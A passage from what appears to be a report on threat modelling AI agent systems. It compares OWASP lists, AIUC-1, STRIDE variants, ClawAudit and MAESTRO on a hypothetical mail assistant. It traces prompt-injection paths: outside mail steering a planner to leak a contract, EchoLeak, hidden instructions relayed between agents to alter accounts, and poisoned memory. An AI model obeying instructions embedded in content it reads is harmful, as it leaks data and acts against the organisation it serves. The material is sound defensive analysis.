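Each question added to the checklist covers only one shape of path. Asking whether any planner that reads outside mail also has the mail tool does distinguish the two versions, but that question is about two connections at once, so the checklist is no longer flat. It also misses other paths. Suppose the company changes the closed version so that both planners share one memory. The answer is still no, but a stranger's mail can now get the inbox planner to store a note, which the files planner reads a week later and acts on. The reviewer could add a question about shared memory, and then one about shared files after the next missed threat. A reviewer who follows the connections on a diagram can find all of these paths the same way.

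A checklist can still show that a system is insecure, sometimes with a single bad answer. If the host hands its credentials to anyone who asks, it hardly matters how the other components connect. But a system can be insecure even when every answer is good. This argument doesn't show how many cross-boundary threats real teams miss, which would have to be measured.

### EchoLeak

EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), the Copilot flaw that Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is a real case that has much in common with the open version. The attack path led from an outside e-mail through retrieval and the model to the attacker's server.

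In *Threat modeling agentic AI*, Schneider (2026) imagines what a team might have concluded if it had reviewed this type of assistant one component at a time.

| Component | Conclusion of the imagined review |
|---|---|
| Mail ingestion | Access to the mailbox requires authentication and has limits; standard controls partly verify the sender |
| Retrieval | The system parses and filters its inputs and places no direct trust in what it retrieves |
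| Planner and model | Access to the model and its standing instructions is under control; the planner assigns no privileges to users |
| Tool connections | Only approved tools are available, with permission checks; no tool offers a way to gain privileges by itself |

All four pass. Schneider, a consultant who reviews the security of agent systems, concludes that attacks like EchoLeak lead the system through a series of legitimate states without breaking individual components. Schneider reports that reviews of this kind repeatedly find familiar threats, such as forged identities and tampered inputs, but miss multi-step attacks. This is one practitioner's experience, and Schneider gives no counts and sells the alternative.

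The imagined review is an illustration, not a record of what Microsoft's reviewers found. A real review might have found a defect in one of Copilot's parts. The imagined review is also too generous, because a strict reviewer would fail the second row. "No direct trust" is a rule without a mechanism, like the rule about outside mail at F1. But the same reviewer would have to fail the closed version of the mail assistant for the same reason, so a stricter component review would misjudge the mail assistant instead of Copilot.

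Microsoft's emergency patches don't show where the fault lay, either. Blocking an attack path at any one point stops the attack, so a fix in one component could work even if the flaw was in how the components were combined.

A list can at least tell a team that attacks of this kind exist. OWASP's (2025) launch post for the Top 10 connects ASI01 with hidden prompts that made copilots leak data, which gives a team reading it today good reason to worry about its own assistant. The Top 10 came out six months after the disclosure, but the general threat was on a list well before that. Prompt injection was the first entry in the 2025 edition of OWASP's list for language model applications, yet the route through Copilot was still open.

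### Entries about interactions

The lists do include threats that arise between components. T12 covers messages between agents, T14 covers the trust and delegation between them, and T16 covers the protocols they use. In the Top 10, ASI07 and ASI08 also address threats between components. OWASP also warns that agents can chain tools in unexpected ways and bypass security controls even when every tool enforces its own restrictions. In one of its examples for T13, a rogue agent sends a fraudulent payment through several agents with low privileges. Each approves a fragment, and the payment never reaches the manual check.

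The people who wrote the lists understand the problem, but each entry describes a kind of threat and leaves open where it arises in a particular system. Schneider gives the example of a customer service system with four agents: a triage agent that sorts requests, a knowledge agent that looks things up, a transaction agent that changes accounts, and a supervisor that coordinates them. A customer's request contains hidden instructions, which the triage agent passes to the knowledge agent. The knowledge agent retrieves the right information and passes it on with the instructions. The transaction agent mistakes the instructions for a validated order and changes an account. The supervisor logs the change as legitimate because every agent followed the protocol.

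T12 applies to this system, but it is a single entry covering all twelve possible one-way channels between the four agents. Schneider recommends that the triage agent, which reads strangers' text, be unable to instruct the transaction agent, and that sensitive changes require a person's approval. To arrive at this remedy, a team has to know which agent reads outside text, which one can do damage, and how a message gets from one to the other.

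The team could check T12 separately for each channel, which would be a real improvement, but it would first need a drawing of the channels. Even then it might find nothing wrong, because each agent is only doing its job when it forwards a request or retrieves an article. The attack becomes visible when somebody compares the account change at the end with what the customer was entitled to ask for at the beginning.

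### Questions about the architecture

OWASP's decision path may seem to be an exception to this argument because its user has to describe the system before selecting any threats. This filter is sensible, since an agent without memory doesn't need a long discussion of memory poisoning, and a team with one agent can put off the three entries about multi-agent systems.

However, the six questions cover only which capabilities a system has, not how they connect. The open and closed versions of the mail assistant both plan their own steps, keep memories, use tools, rely on authentication and work with people. It is debatable whether two planners that never exchange anything count as interacting agents, but the answer is the same for both versions. The path therefore selects the same threats for both, even though only one can leak the contract.

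OWASP's decision path starts with threats to a single agent and is meant to lead a security team to work out how those threats spread through connected agents, but it doesn't include a procedure for that second step. OWASP addresses the step separately in its *Multi-Agentic system Threat Modeling Guide v1.0* (2025), which applies the threat list to systems of several agents. It also refers readers to MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into layers and has a checklist for threats that cross them.

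### The case for simple lists

The lists are simple on purpose. OWASP's guide doesn't follow a methodology because, OWASP argues, methodologies can "impose cognitive barriers, deterring newcomers" from understanding threats to new technology. A second reason is that the guide covers only agentic threats, while MAESTRO also covers traditional ones.

OWASP cites no study for the claim about newcomers, but it is plausible. A developer who has never modelled a threat will probably get more from seventeen named examples than from a blank diagram and a manual. A list also gives people in different companies the same words for the same problem. If the alternative is no threat modelling at all, a flat checklist is clearly better.

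A flat checklist usually isn't the only option. A team can also follow the connections between components, which takes a diagram and some patience. For the mail assistant, this means asking where text that arrives at F1 can end up, and a newcomer can answer that from the table of ten flows. The list then becomes more useful, because the newcomer can look up each stage of the path in it. Schneider works in roughly this order, tracing attacks through the system first and then labelling the steps with OWASP's entries. OWASP also recommends that practitioners choose a methodology that suits their organisation, so its guide is better used as a reference alongside a method than as a replacement for one.

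### The AIUC-1 crosswalk

People are most tempted to treat a list as sufficient when a certificate depends on it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company publishes AIUC-1, a standard that companies can have their AI agents audited against. As Schneider describes it, the standard has about fifty requirements, covering areas such as privacy, security and reliability. An accredited auditor issues a certificate that lasts a year, with new tests every quarter. Core controls apply by default, while supplemental controls count only if the company and its auditor include them in the audit.

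OWASP's *AIUC-1* (2026), published on May 25, is a crosswalk, a table that matches each of the Top 10 risks with the relevant requirements and each requirement with the relevant risks. B006, on preventing unauthorised actions by agents, and D003, on restricting unsafe tool calls, are each listed as a main answer to six of the ten risks. These counts don't measure the share of possible attacks that the two requirements cover, since the crosswalk, in its own words, "identifies relevance, not sufficiency".

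Schneider illustrates the difference with supply chain risks, which the crosswalk maps to requirement E006. That requirement calls for checks on the suppliers of a system's models. A team worried about a malicious MCP server would find its risk matched to E006, but E006 doesn't require the team to check who wrote the server.

The crosswalk also lists eight areas where OWASP recommends a control that the standard, as of May, lacked or only partly covered. Schneider compared these gaps with the standard's July 2026 release.

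| Gap | Where it lies | In the July 2026 release | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Communication between agents | Between agents | Core: agents authenticate each other. Supplemental: signed messages | Protection against an attacker who resends an old, genuine message |
| 2. Agent identity and containment | Between an agent and the tools or agents it deals with | Supplemental: a verifiable identity for each agent; no silent inheritance of permissions | Kill switches; containment at run time |
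| 3. Proof of origin for supplied parts | Where tools, prompts and documents enter | Supplemental: signed code; detection of changed tool definitions | Signed tool manifests; version control for prompts |
| 4. Containing cascading failures | Between the planner and whatever carries out its plans; also in memory | Core: rate limits, transaction caps and automatic cut-offs for tool calls | Isolation of planner from executor; caps on how far damage can spread |
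| 5. Control of tools | Between the planner and its tools | Core: registration of approved tool servers; a log of every call. Supplemental: logs of delegation between agents | Checks that a tool does only what its description promises |
| 6. Monitoring at run time | Inside the running agent, and between its tools and the machines | Core: monitoring of the agent's actions. Supplemental: sandboxes; policy checks before an action | Nothing specific, but important parts are supplemental |
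| 7. Abuse of resources and money | In the agent's own cycle; sometimes across agents | Core: quotas and time limits for each tool | Cost controls; alerts for unusual spending |
| 8. Fixed formats for inputs and outputs | Between the agent's code and the model | Core: validation of outputs. Supplemental: validation of what goes into and out of MCP tools | Fixed formats at the connection with the model itself |

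By July, AIUC-1 had largely filled gap 5 and partly filled the other seven. The standard changes every quarter, so later releases may have gone further.

Schneider argues that the gaps lie on the boundaries between parts of an agent system, while the standard's core controls mostly apply within the parts. This fits gaps 1, 4, 5 and 8 well, and gap 2 fairly well, since an agent's identity matters when it makes a request to another component. Gap 3 concerns what enters the system from outside. Gaps 6 and 7 fit less well, because the crosswalk describes gap 6 as malicious activity inside an agent's own runtime rather than at its interface with the outside world, and an agent can waste a budget without involving other components. Schneider also chose the zones that define the boundaries, and with five zones in a small system, almost any control can be placed near a boundary. The pattern is suggestive,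 but eight gaps in one standard are weak evidence for a general rule.

Gap 4 matters most for the two versions of the mail assistant. The closed version is safe from the leak because its inbox planner has no connection to the component that sends mail, and isolation between planner and executor is one of the things Schneider found missing in July. B006 partly addresses this, since Schneider reads it as calling for separation between the triage agent and the transaction agent in the customer service example. But the first evidence B006 requires is a configuration showing which services an agent may reach. A company with the open version could honestly provide a configuration that lists the mail tool as approved, and might well pass.

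Schneider therefore starts with the attack path and then consults the standard. If blocking a path needs a control that AIUC-1 doesn't require, the team records the path as the reason for that control. Otherwise, someone who later trims the controls to match the standard may remove the one that blocks the attack.

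## Applying STRIDE to components, data flows and boundaries

Schneider's advice to start from the attack path only helps a team that can find the path. A team with a data flow diagram will probably try STRIDE first, because it has a procedure for working through the diagram. Shostack recalls in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* (2008) that Microsoft introduced this procedure because brainstorming, even by experts, left gaps and was hard to repeat.

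### STRIDE per element

In STRIDE per element, an analyst checks each element of the diagram for only the threat categories that usually affect that kind of element. The method came from an unpublished analysis in which Shawn Hernan and Michael Howard of Microsoft studied past security flaws. The table applies Hernan and colleagues' categories for each kind of element to the mail assistant.

| Kind of element | Categories to consider | In the mail assistant | Questions |
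|---|---|---|---|
| Process | All six | Mail ingestion, planner, tool runner, deployment host | 4 × 6 = 24 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | Document store, memory | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | F1 to F10 | 10 × 3 = 30 |
| Outside party | Spoofing, repudiation | Outside sender, user, outside recipient | 3 × 2 = 6 |
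| **Total** | | **19 elements** | **66** |

The host could go in the data store row or the process row. It is the store that the credentials come from, but it counts as a process here because it also runs the code that hands them out. As a data store, it would get three questions, and the total would be 63.

Logs get a question about repudiation in addition to those in the row for data stores, because an attacker may attack the log to hide what happened. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What Does STRIDE Have to Do with Threat Modeling* gives the example of flooding a log with entries. If the mail assistant's diagram showed a log of tool calls as a separate store, it would add four questions.

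The table reflects the kinds of flaw for which Microsoft issued updates at the time, and Shostack expected other organisations to extend or replace it.

### The path that no question covers

The path F1, F2, F3, F5, F10 runs from the outside sender through mail ingestion, the document store, the planner and the tool runner to the outside recipient. Forty of the 66 questions concern an element on this path, but each question covers a single element, so none covers the path as a whole. The table below gives the closest question at each main step, with its answer for an assistant whose components all work as designed.

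| Element | Nearest question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | Can anyone alter the mail on its way in? | No, the stranger's words arrive as written |
| F2 | Can anyone alter the text on its way to the store? | No, the store gets an exact copy |
| Document store | Can anyone change files without permission? | No, mail ingestion may add mails and does nothing else |
| F3 | Can anyone else read the files on their way to the planner? | No |
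| Planner | Can anyone get it to do more than they are entitled to? | **Yes, text in a mail can steer it** |
| F5 | Can anyone alter the tool call? | No |
| Tool runner | Can anyone pose as the planner and give it orders? | No |
| F10 | Can anyone intercept the message on its way out? | No, the connection is encrypted |

The "yes" at the planner is a valid finding, but the team can't tell from it alone whether the likely damage is a bad summary or a lost contract. To work that out, somebody has to combine the answer with what F3 can bring in and where F10 can go, and the procedure has no step for this.

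An analyst who already suspects the leak can file it under information disclosure or elevation of privilege, but the procedure doesn't prompt an analyst to connect the leak's two ends and so discover it. The open and closed versions of the assistant, with their two planners, have the same number of elements of each kind, so the procedure produces the same number of questions in each category for both.

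Hernan and colleagues acknowledged in 2006 that nobody could yet show that components immune to spoofing on their own stay immune when joined. They wrote that threats often appear only when systems are combined, usually because the combination breaks an assumption that one of the systems relied on. They also advised analysts not to spend too much time tracing a threat's consequences. This saves effort when the analysis will cover each consequence under another question anyway, but it is bad advice for the mail assistant, because most of the harm from a steerable planner comes from those consequences.

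### STRIDE per interaction

STRIDE per interaction partly connects the elements, because the analyst considers each flow together with the elements at its two ends. At F3, the document store sends text to the planner, which naturally raises the question of what happens if an attacker wrote that text. In STRIDE per element, the questions about F3 cover only what happens to the text in transit.

The analyst still looks at one link at a time, but the outside sender is two flows before F3 and the outside recipient is two flows after it. In the open version of the assistant, the dangerous interaction is between the inbox planner and the tool runner. An analyst can recognize the danger only by remembering, from a different interaction, that this planner reads outside mail.

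Mbaka and Tuma (2022) compared the two procedures in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, in which 45 master's students, nearly all in pairs, analysed a home monitoring system. Teams working per element found 5.3 correct threats on average, and teams working per interaction found 5.9. The share of reported threats that were correct was 40% and 43%, respectively. Neither difference was statistically significant, but a further test could not establish that the procedures were equivalent. The original experiment, with 110 students, also found no significant difference in the share that was correct. It did find a significant difference in recall, the share of the real threats that a team finds, but the replication did not measure recall. In both experiments, students identified fewer cases of elevation of privilege, the category closest to the mail assistant's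 leak, than of most other categories.

These results provide little evidence about attack paths. In the replication, students entered each threat in a template with room for one element, so a team that noticed a five-step attack would have had no place to record the whole path. An answer counted as correct only if it had the right element and category.

### Leaving out the flows inside a boundary

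The number of questions grows quickly with the system. The business system that Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues diagrammed, with 10 processes, 7 stores and 27 flows, would need 162 questions, not counting those about outside parties. Developers can shorten the list by considering only flows that cross a boundary. A draft guideline from UC Davis has developers identify threats at each trust boundary, and Leath and Huang say traditional threat modelling works this way.

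Suppose the company draws one line around the assistant's six components because it owns and trusts them all. Only F1, F4 and F10 cross the line, so the other seven flows drop off the list, along with 21 questions. F2 is one of the seven, because mail ingestion and the document store both belong to the company. But F2 carries strangers' text into a store that the company trusts, where it is kept alongside the company's contracts. F2 is also the last point where that text is easy to tell apart from the company's own, since everything on F2 came from mail, while F3 carries mail and company files together. The shortened list still includes the incoming mail and the outgoing message, but not the link between them.

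Hernan and colleagues write that a strict theorist would not worry about anything wholly inside a boundary, while a practitioner would reply that anything can fail. They compromise by giving more effort to exposed flows and some effort to the rest. Nagaraja and Bahsi instead assumed, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System* (2025), that flows inside a boundary were safe.

The compromise would keep F2 on the list, but near the bottom. The underlying problem is how people usually draw boundaries. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling* lists divisions between networks, virtual machines and operating system processes among its examples. By that standard, whether F2 crosses a boundary depends on whether mail ingestion and the document store run as separate processes, not on who wrote the text.

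A test that considers who wrote the content, like the one applied earlier to F3 and F9, would keep F2. It would also keep almost everything else, because a stranger may also have influenced the tool calls (F5) and the notes (F7 and F8). It might drop only F6, and only if every tool returns nothing but company data. For the mail assistant, the filter either omits a step in the attack path or saves very little work.

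### ASTRIDE and STRIDE-AI

*ASTRIDE* (Bandara, Hass and colleagues, 2025) adds a seventh category to STRIDE, A, for attacks specific to AI agents, including prompt injection, context poisoning, unsafe tool invocation and the subversion of a model's reasoning. It also automates the analysis. Three models that can process images each examine an image of the system diagram and list threats. A separate reasoning model then merges the lists and records each threat's category, affected component, description and mitigation.

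Bandara and colleagues trained the image models on about 1,200 synthetic diagrams with labelled threats. They report the models' error during training, which shows signs that one model was overfitting, and compare results on sample diagrams before and after training. Before training, a Llama model found only prompt injection, at the component that processes prompts. After training, it also found context poisoning in the reasoning core and unsafe tool invocation in the tool module. Although the researchers set aside a sixth of the diagrams for testing, they give no figures for how many threats the system finds, misses or falsely reports. Their conclusion that ASTRIDE significantly improves accuracy therefore has little support.

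The Llama model's three findings look like steps in one attack, in which untrusted text enters the prompt, stays in the context and triggers a tool. ASTRIDE reports them as separate threats to separate components. The new category helps an analyst who has never heard of prompt injection to consider it, but the team still has to work out how the findings connect.

*STRIDE-AI* (Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz, 2026) keeps the six STRIDE categories but redefines them. Spoofing becomes impersonating a model's service, tampering becomes poisoning data or models, and repudiation becomes losing track of where an output came from. Information disclosure becomes model inversion, in which an attacker queries a model until it reveals its training data. Denial of service means exhausting computing resources, and elevation of privilege means bypassing a model's safety guardrails.

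These meanings suit a company that trains a model better than one that connects a model to its mailbox. The contract in the mail assistant example was never in the training data, so leaking it isn't model inversion. If a team replaced the old meanings with the new ones, it would lose the category that best describes this harm.

In STRIDE-AI, analysts map the flow of data to the model, mark "Probabilistic Trust Boundaries" on the map, and look for threats at each one. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz do not define the term, which presumably means a boundary whose rule holds only some of the time. For example, a model may usually ignore instructions in an email but sometimes follow them. Marking such boundaries would be useful, but without a definition, two analysts could easily mark different places.

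The test of STRIDE-AI used a chatbot in an isolated environment that answered questions about a fictional company's products and read customers' e-mails. Each of 50 hostile prompts was tried three times. About 80% of the attempts succeeded before defences were added and about 15% afterwards. The defences stripped markup from retrieved documents and wrapped outside text in markers. The results show how well these two defences worked, but the test didn't measure how many threats STRIDE-AI finds or compare it with ordinary STRIDE. Each attack was judged by the chatbot's response, so the test also didn't cover what a tool might have done next.

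### ClawAudit

The figures are much better for ClawAudit, a set of rules for finding security flaws in an agent's source code. Zhang, Li and colleagues (*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes*, 2026) built it for agents that run on a user's own machine and tested it on OpenClaw. It examines the runtime, meaning the code that builds prompts, interprets the model's responses, runs tools and checks permissions.

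They began with a data flow diagram of OpenClaw and identified three main boundaries: where user input enters the agent's core, where the core hands work to tools and add-on skills, and where the agent reaches out to the network. At each boundary they asked three questions:

1. What data under an attacker's control crosses here?
2. What privileged operation follows once the data is across?
3. Which component handles the step from one to the other?

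For F3 in the mail assistant, the three answers would be a stranger's mail, sending a message with the company's credentials, and the code that assembles the planner's input. This gives the analyst a better start on tracing the attack path than any of the 66 questions does, because asking what follows leads them from F3 to F5 and F10.

Zhang and colleagues then worked through the STRIDE categories. They left out denial of service, which mostly shows up only while a program runs, and repudiation, which they considered a matter of logging. They split tampering in two because the code that puts text into a prompt differs from the code that passes data to a tool. This left five boundaries, for which they wrote rules in the code analysers Semgrep, which matches patterns in the structure of code, and CodeQL, which queries a database of how parts of a program relate.

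| Boundary | STRIDE category | What the code must make sure of | Semgrep rules | CodeQL queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt | Tampering | Text is safe to put among trusted instructions | 3 | 4 |
| Before execution | Tampering | An input is safe to run or load | 5 | 3 |
| Around resources | Elevation of privilege | An action stays within its permitted files, sandbox and size | 14 | 12 |
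| Before anything leaves | Information disclosure | A web request, log line or error message is safe to send | 13 | 7 |
| At the entrance | Spoofing | The caller may use this function | 9 | 4 |

Three more Semgrep rules cover flaws in web pages and fall outside the five boundaries, bringing the totals to 47 rules and 30 queries. Many of them look for a risky operation with no matching safety check nearby. One finds code that inserts a working folder's path into the model's standing instructions without sanitizing it, because an attacker could hide instructions in the folder's name.

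For the test, Zhang and colleagues collected 602 security advisories (public notices of flaws) that OpenClaw published between January 31 and May 15, 2026. They could recover suitable vulnerable code for 446 of them. They wrote the rules from the 229 advisories published before April 1, and collected the other 217 only after finishing the rules. Recall here is the share of advisories that a configuration detected.

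| Configuration | 229 earlier advisories | 217 later advisories |
|---|---|---|
| Semgrep, standard rules | 25.3% | 21.7% |
| Semgrep with ClawAudit | 65.5% | 66.8% |
| CodeQL, standard queries | 12.2% | 13.8% |
| CodeQL with ClawAudit | 79.0% | 75.1% |

Recall was about as high on the later advisories as on the earlier ones, which is good evidence that the rules capture recurring kinds of flaw in OpenClaw. The gains were largest for flaws with a recognisable pattern in the code. In 15 advisories, a program could follow a link to a file it should not touch. Semgrep's standard rules detected none of these, and ClawAudit raised that to 13. It did worse on blocklists with missing entries, where recall was 37.5% with Semgrep and 50% with CodeQL. These flaws are hard to detect because the code alone doesn't show what the blocklist's owner meant to forbid.

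The ClawAudit configurations had poor precision on OpenClaw's live code. Across 16,433 files, they produced 3,473 findings in Semgrep and 3,756 in CodeQL. A reviewer checked 25 findings from each tool and judged three from each correct, or 12%. With samples this small, the true rate for either tool could plausibly be from about 3% to 31%. A finding counted as correct if the code matched the pattern the rule described, even if nobody had shown how to exploit it. All six correct findings came from narrow rules, and none came from the rules that fired most often.

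The low precision casts some doubt on the recall figures too. An advisory counted as detected if the tool flagged anything in a file that the fix later changed, even something unrelated to the flaw. Rules that fire often will sometimes flag the right file by luck. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge this, and chose the criterion because fixes often change code some distance from the flaw. But they had no control group. Running the same rules on files from non-security changes would have shown how much of the recall is luck.

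### Knowledge of agents or search by boundary

The jump from 21.7% to 66.8% may reflect how well Zhang and colleagues knew OpenClaw, so it can't show that searching boundary by boundary works. The standard rules were written for software in general, while Zhang and colleagues wrote theirs after studying 229 flaws in OpenClaw, the program they were going to test. They knew what its functions were called and which checks its developers tended to forget. Anyone with that knowledge might have written equally good rules from an unsorted list of advisories.

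Using two code analysers helps separate the effect of the rules from the effect of the analyser, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the boundaries, because both sets of rules came from the same boundaries and the same 229 advisories. To do that, a second team would have to write rules from the same advisories without the boundaries. The distribution of rules suggests that the advisories contributed much of the gain. The boundaries around resources and before anything leaves the system have the most rules because the flaws there took many different forms in the advisories. My guess is that the boundaries helped the researchers stay organised and that knowledge of OpenClaw produced most of the gain, but nobody has tested this.

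ClawAudit also looks for a different kind of problem from the mail assistant's leak. Zhang and colleagues say that an agent can be unsafe even if each component is correct, because the runtime between them may fail to preserve the guarantees they rely on. But the runtime makes up much of the mail assistant's planner and tool runner. Each advisory describes a flaw that somebody fixed by changing particular files. The mail assistant can leak without any such flaw, so high recall on these advisories is little evidence that ClawAudit would find the leak.

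### Whether STRIDE is adequate for agents

Critics argue that STRIDE was made for a different kind of software. Bandara and colleagues say it is poorly equipped for agents, and Bishop Fox says it breaks down because an agent can be several kinds of element at once. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* points out that traditional threat modelling developed around software with predictable inputs and outputs.

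Bishop Fox's objection matters less for STRIDE-per-element than it seems to. The method already applies all six threat categories to a process, so also drawing the planner as a data store, a data flow and an external entity would add no new category. Unpredictability is a bigger problem for estimating a threat's likelihood than for listing the threat, because the model's connections limit what it can do regardless of its output.

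STRIDE's defenders can reply that many teams apply it to components but not to data flows. Shostack says that Microsoft chose data flow diagrams partly because so many attacks follow the flow of data, and *Threat modeling framework*, a Microsoft training page, tells analysts to examine each element "including each one's interactions". The imagined component review of an assistant like Copilot found nothing wrong, but it had no rows for data flows, and it would be unfair to blame STRIDE for that omission.

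The defence has limits, though. The 66 questions for the mail assistant include 30 about flows, but none of them describes the path. STRIDE has suitable categories for the leak and covers the right elements, but it lacks a step for joining the answers, and adding a seventh category doesn't supply one.

In *PHANTOM-B*, Shostack (2026) proposes using STRIDE on the whole system, with ordinary data flow diagrams, and adding eight prompts for the parts that contain a language model. The eight are prompt injection, hallucination, anthropomorphization (treating the model as a person), answers that nobody can explain, training problems, over-reliance, missing security engineering and biases. He keeps the list short because, as Shostack + Associates' *Threat Modeling LLMs* (2026) reports, teams that work through longer AI catalogues often rediscover threats STRIDE already covers.

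Shostack gives no figures on what PHANTOM-B finds, and his firm sells training in threat modelling. But for a language model, he suggests asking whether the team controls both the data the model can access and the places where that information can go. This is unusually helpful for the planner because it covers F3 and F10 together. He also suggests asking how someone could inject a prompt, which leads back to F1. A team that answers both questions has most of the information it needs to find the leak, but it still has to notice that the answers are related.

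## Dividing the system into layers and searching across them

With STRIDE, the team has to notice on its own when two of its answers belong to the same attack. MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk, and Outcome) adds a separate step for finding such connections. Analysts divide the system into seven layers, list the threats within each one, and then look for threats that cross layers. Ken Huang, who co-chairs the AI safety working groups at the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, introduced the framework in February 2025.

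In *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, Huang (2025) reviews six older methods, including STRIDE, before proposing a new one. Huang argues that the older methods don't adequately cover attacks against machine learning models, the unpredictable choices of autonomous agents, or agents that collude or compete.

### The seven layers

The table shows two threats from each of Huang's seven lists.

| Layer | What it contains | Two typical threats |
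|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The language model or other model at the agent's core | An attacker copies the model by querying it; a hidden trigger changes the model's behaviour |
| 2. Data operations | Databases, document retrieval and data processing | An attacker alters stored data; an attacker steals it |
| 3. Agent frameworks | The toolkits that developers build agents with | A library contains malicious code; poor input checks let an attacker inject code |
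| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | The machines and cloud services that run the agent | A container image contains malicious code; an attacker moves from one system to the next |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Tests, logs and monitoring | An attacker falsifies monitoring data to hide an incident; logs expose sensitive information |
| 6. Security and compliance | Controls that apply to all the other layers, including AI agents that do security work | An attacker evades a security agent; a security agent breaks privacy rules |
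| 7. Agent ecosystem | The users, applications and other agents that the agent deals with | An attacker gets an agent to misuse its tools; a malicious agent poses as a legitimate one |

The procedure has six steps. The team sorts the system's components into the layers, goes through each layer's list of threats, and looks for threats that arise from interactions between layers. It then rates the threats by likelihood and impact, plans mitigations, and finally puts them in place and monitors for new threats.

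Huang gives much more help with the second step than with the third. The seven lists contain 50 threats, 13 of them in layer 7. Huang lists only five cross-layer threats: supply chain attacks, movement from one compromised layer to another, privilege escalation, data leakage, and a corrupted goal that spreads from one agent to others. To find more, the analyst should consider how a vulnerability in one layer could affect the rest. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into a container (layer 4) and uses that access to put malicious data in the agent's data store (layer 2). The data then corrupts the model's next update (layer 1).

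None of the seven lists includes prompt injection. The article mentions it later as a risk for conversational agents that accept a wide range of inputs, and its example is a prompt that gets past a chatbot's safety filters. The entries on goal manipulation and tool misuse cover the effects that mail from a stranger might have. But a team that followed the second step exactly would go through 50 threats without reading that text in a document can act as an instruction.

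### The mail assistant in layers

Huang describes each layer in a sentence or two, which isn't enough to place every component. The MAESTRO playbook, a free online manual, lists the components in each layer. MAESTRO's *Changelog* (2026) dates its first version to February 13, 2026. The placements below follow the playbook where it lists a matching component.

| Part of the mail assistant | Layer | Fit |
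|---|---|---|
| Mail ingestion | 2 | Good |
| Document store | 2 | Good |
| Memory | 2 | Fair, since the planner writes its contents |
| Planner | 1 and 3 | Poor: the model is in layer 1 and the code around it in layer 3 |
| Tool runner | 3 | Fair: the tools are in layer 3, but the mail service they call is in layer 4 |
| Deployment host | 4 and 6 | Poor: the machine is in layer 4 and the credentials are in layer 6 |
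| Outside sender, user, outside recipient | 7 | Poor: one layer holds both employees and strangers |

Under the playbook, analysts assign each component a primary layer and note any others it spans, so they can continue even when a component doesn't fit neatly into one layer. Splitting the planner even helps, as it does on a data flow diagram.

Layer 7 causes more trouble because it groups parties that the company trusts to very different degrees. Layer 2 has a similar problem. F2 brings strangers' text into the document store, but it begins and ends in layer 2, so a search for flows between layers would miss it.

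### The search across layers

OWASP adopted MAESTRO for its Multi-Agentic System Threat Modeling Guide of April 23, 2025. Analysts take one layer at a time, consider which threats on OWASP's list could occur there, and add any that are missing. They then look for threats that involve more than one layer. The guide applies this method to three systems: an agent that handles expense claims, the ElizaOS framework for agents that trade cryptocurrency, and MCP.

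The MAESTRO playbook builds on the guide and expands the procedure to ten phases. In the first five, the team describes the business, the architecture, the likely attackers, the trust boundaries and how valuable data moves. The team lists threats in the sixth phase and works on mitigations and reporting in the last four. At each layer, the team also considers four properties of agents that make threats worse: unpredictable output, autonomy, identity handling, and communication between agents.

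The team searches across layers at the end of the sixth phase. It first checks the system against seven patterns. It then traces data flows across layers to find ways of gaining privileges, follows chains of trust from less trusted to more trusted zones, and looks for confused deputies and cascading failures. Finally, it works through a checklist and merges duplicate findings.

The patterns come from MAESTRO's *Cross-Layer Threat Scenarios*. The last column applies them to the mail assistant.

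| Pattern | Layers | In the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A hallucination enters the stored data and leads to a wrong action | 1, 2, 3 | The model invents a delivery date, stores it in memory and later sends it to a customer |
| 2. A flaw in the agent's code opens a way through weak infrastructure and around an approval process | 3, 4, 6 | None, because there is no approval process |
| 3. Poisoned data leads to a wrong decision that spreads to other systems | 2, 3, 7 | A mail plants a false bank account in memory, and the assistant sends it on to colleagues |
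| 4. An agent deletes selected log entries to hide fraud | 3, 5, 6 | None, because the design has no log |
| 5. Each compromised component gives access to the next | All | A mail steers the planner, the tool runner trusts the planner, and the recipient trusts the company's address |
| 6. A confused deputy acts for a user beyond the user's own permissions | 3, 6, 7 | An employee who may not read a contract gets the assistant to send it |
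| 7. Reviewers with too much to check begin to approve everything | 5, 7 | None, because nobody reviews the messages |

The leak of the contract to a stranger doesn't closely match any of these patterns. Pattern 3 covers the right layers, but it describes the spread of bad information rather than a leak. Pattern 6 is similar in concept, but it starts with a logged-in user, and the outside sender never logs in. Pattern 5 fits, though it would fit almost any attack with several steps. A team that checked only the patterns could therefore miss the leak. It would have a better chance of finding it by following the instruction to trace data flows, which doesn't depend on a pattern.

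### The expense claim case

The playbook works through pattern 1 in detail, using the expense agent from OWASP's guide. The guide classes the agent as robotic process automation (software that takes over routine clerical work). A language model (layer 1) does the reasoning, a database (layer 2) supplies the company's expense policy, and tools (layer 3) approve or reject claims. A person (layer 5) checks a sample of the decisions.

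The real policy requires a receipt for any expense over $25. While reasoning about a claim, the model invents a "section 4.2.1", under which expenses below $1,000 need no receipt. The agent keeps this rule in its working memory, which feeds back into the policy database, where nothing marks the rule as the model's own words.

An employee then claims $950 without a receipt. The agent searches for the receipt policy, and the database returns the invented rule because its wording is similar to the search query. The agent concludes that the claim complies, calls the approval tool and triggers the payment. No person reviews the decision before the payment, because claims of this size don't need individual approval.

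The playbook then imagines a separate review of each layer.

| Layer | What its review finds | What its review misses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The model may hallucinate | The hallucination can enter the policy database |
| 2 | The database needs protection from outside tampering | The agent's own model can contaminate it |
| 3 | The agent calls its tools correctly | A correct call can rest on a false rule |
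| 5 | A person checks a sample of decisions | The reason given for a decision may be an invention |

This chain has no attacker, which makes it a good example of harm that arises from interactions between working parts. It is also hard to catch by testing. If the model states the real rule 99 times and the invented one once, as the playbook supposes it might, ten trials would have only about a 10% chance of revealing the problem.

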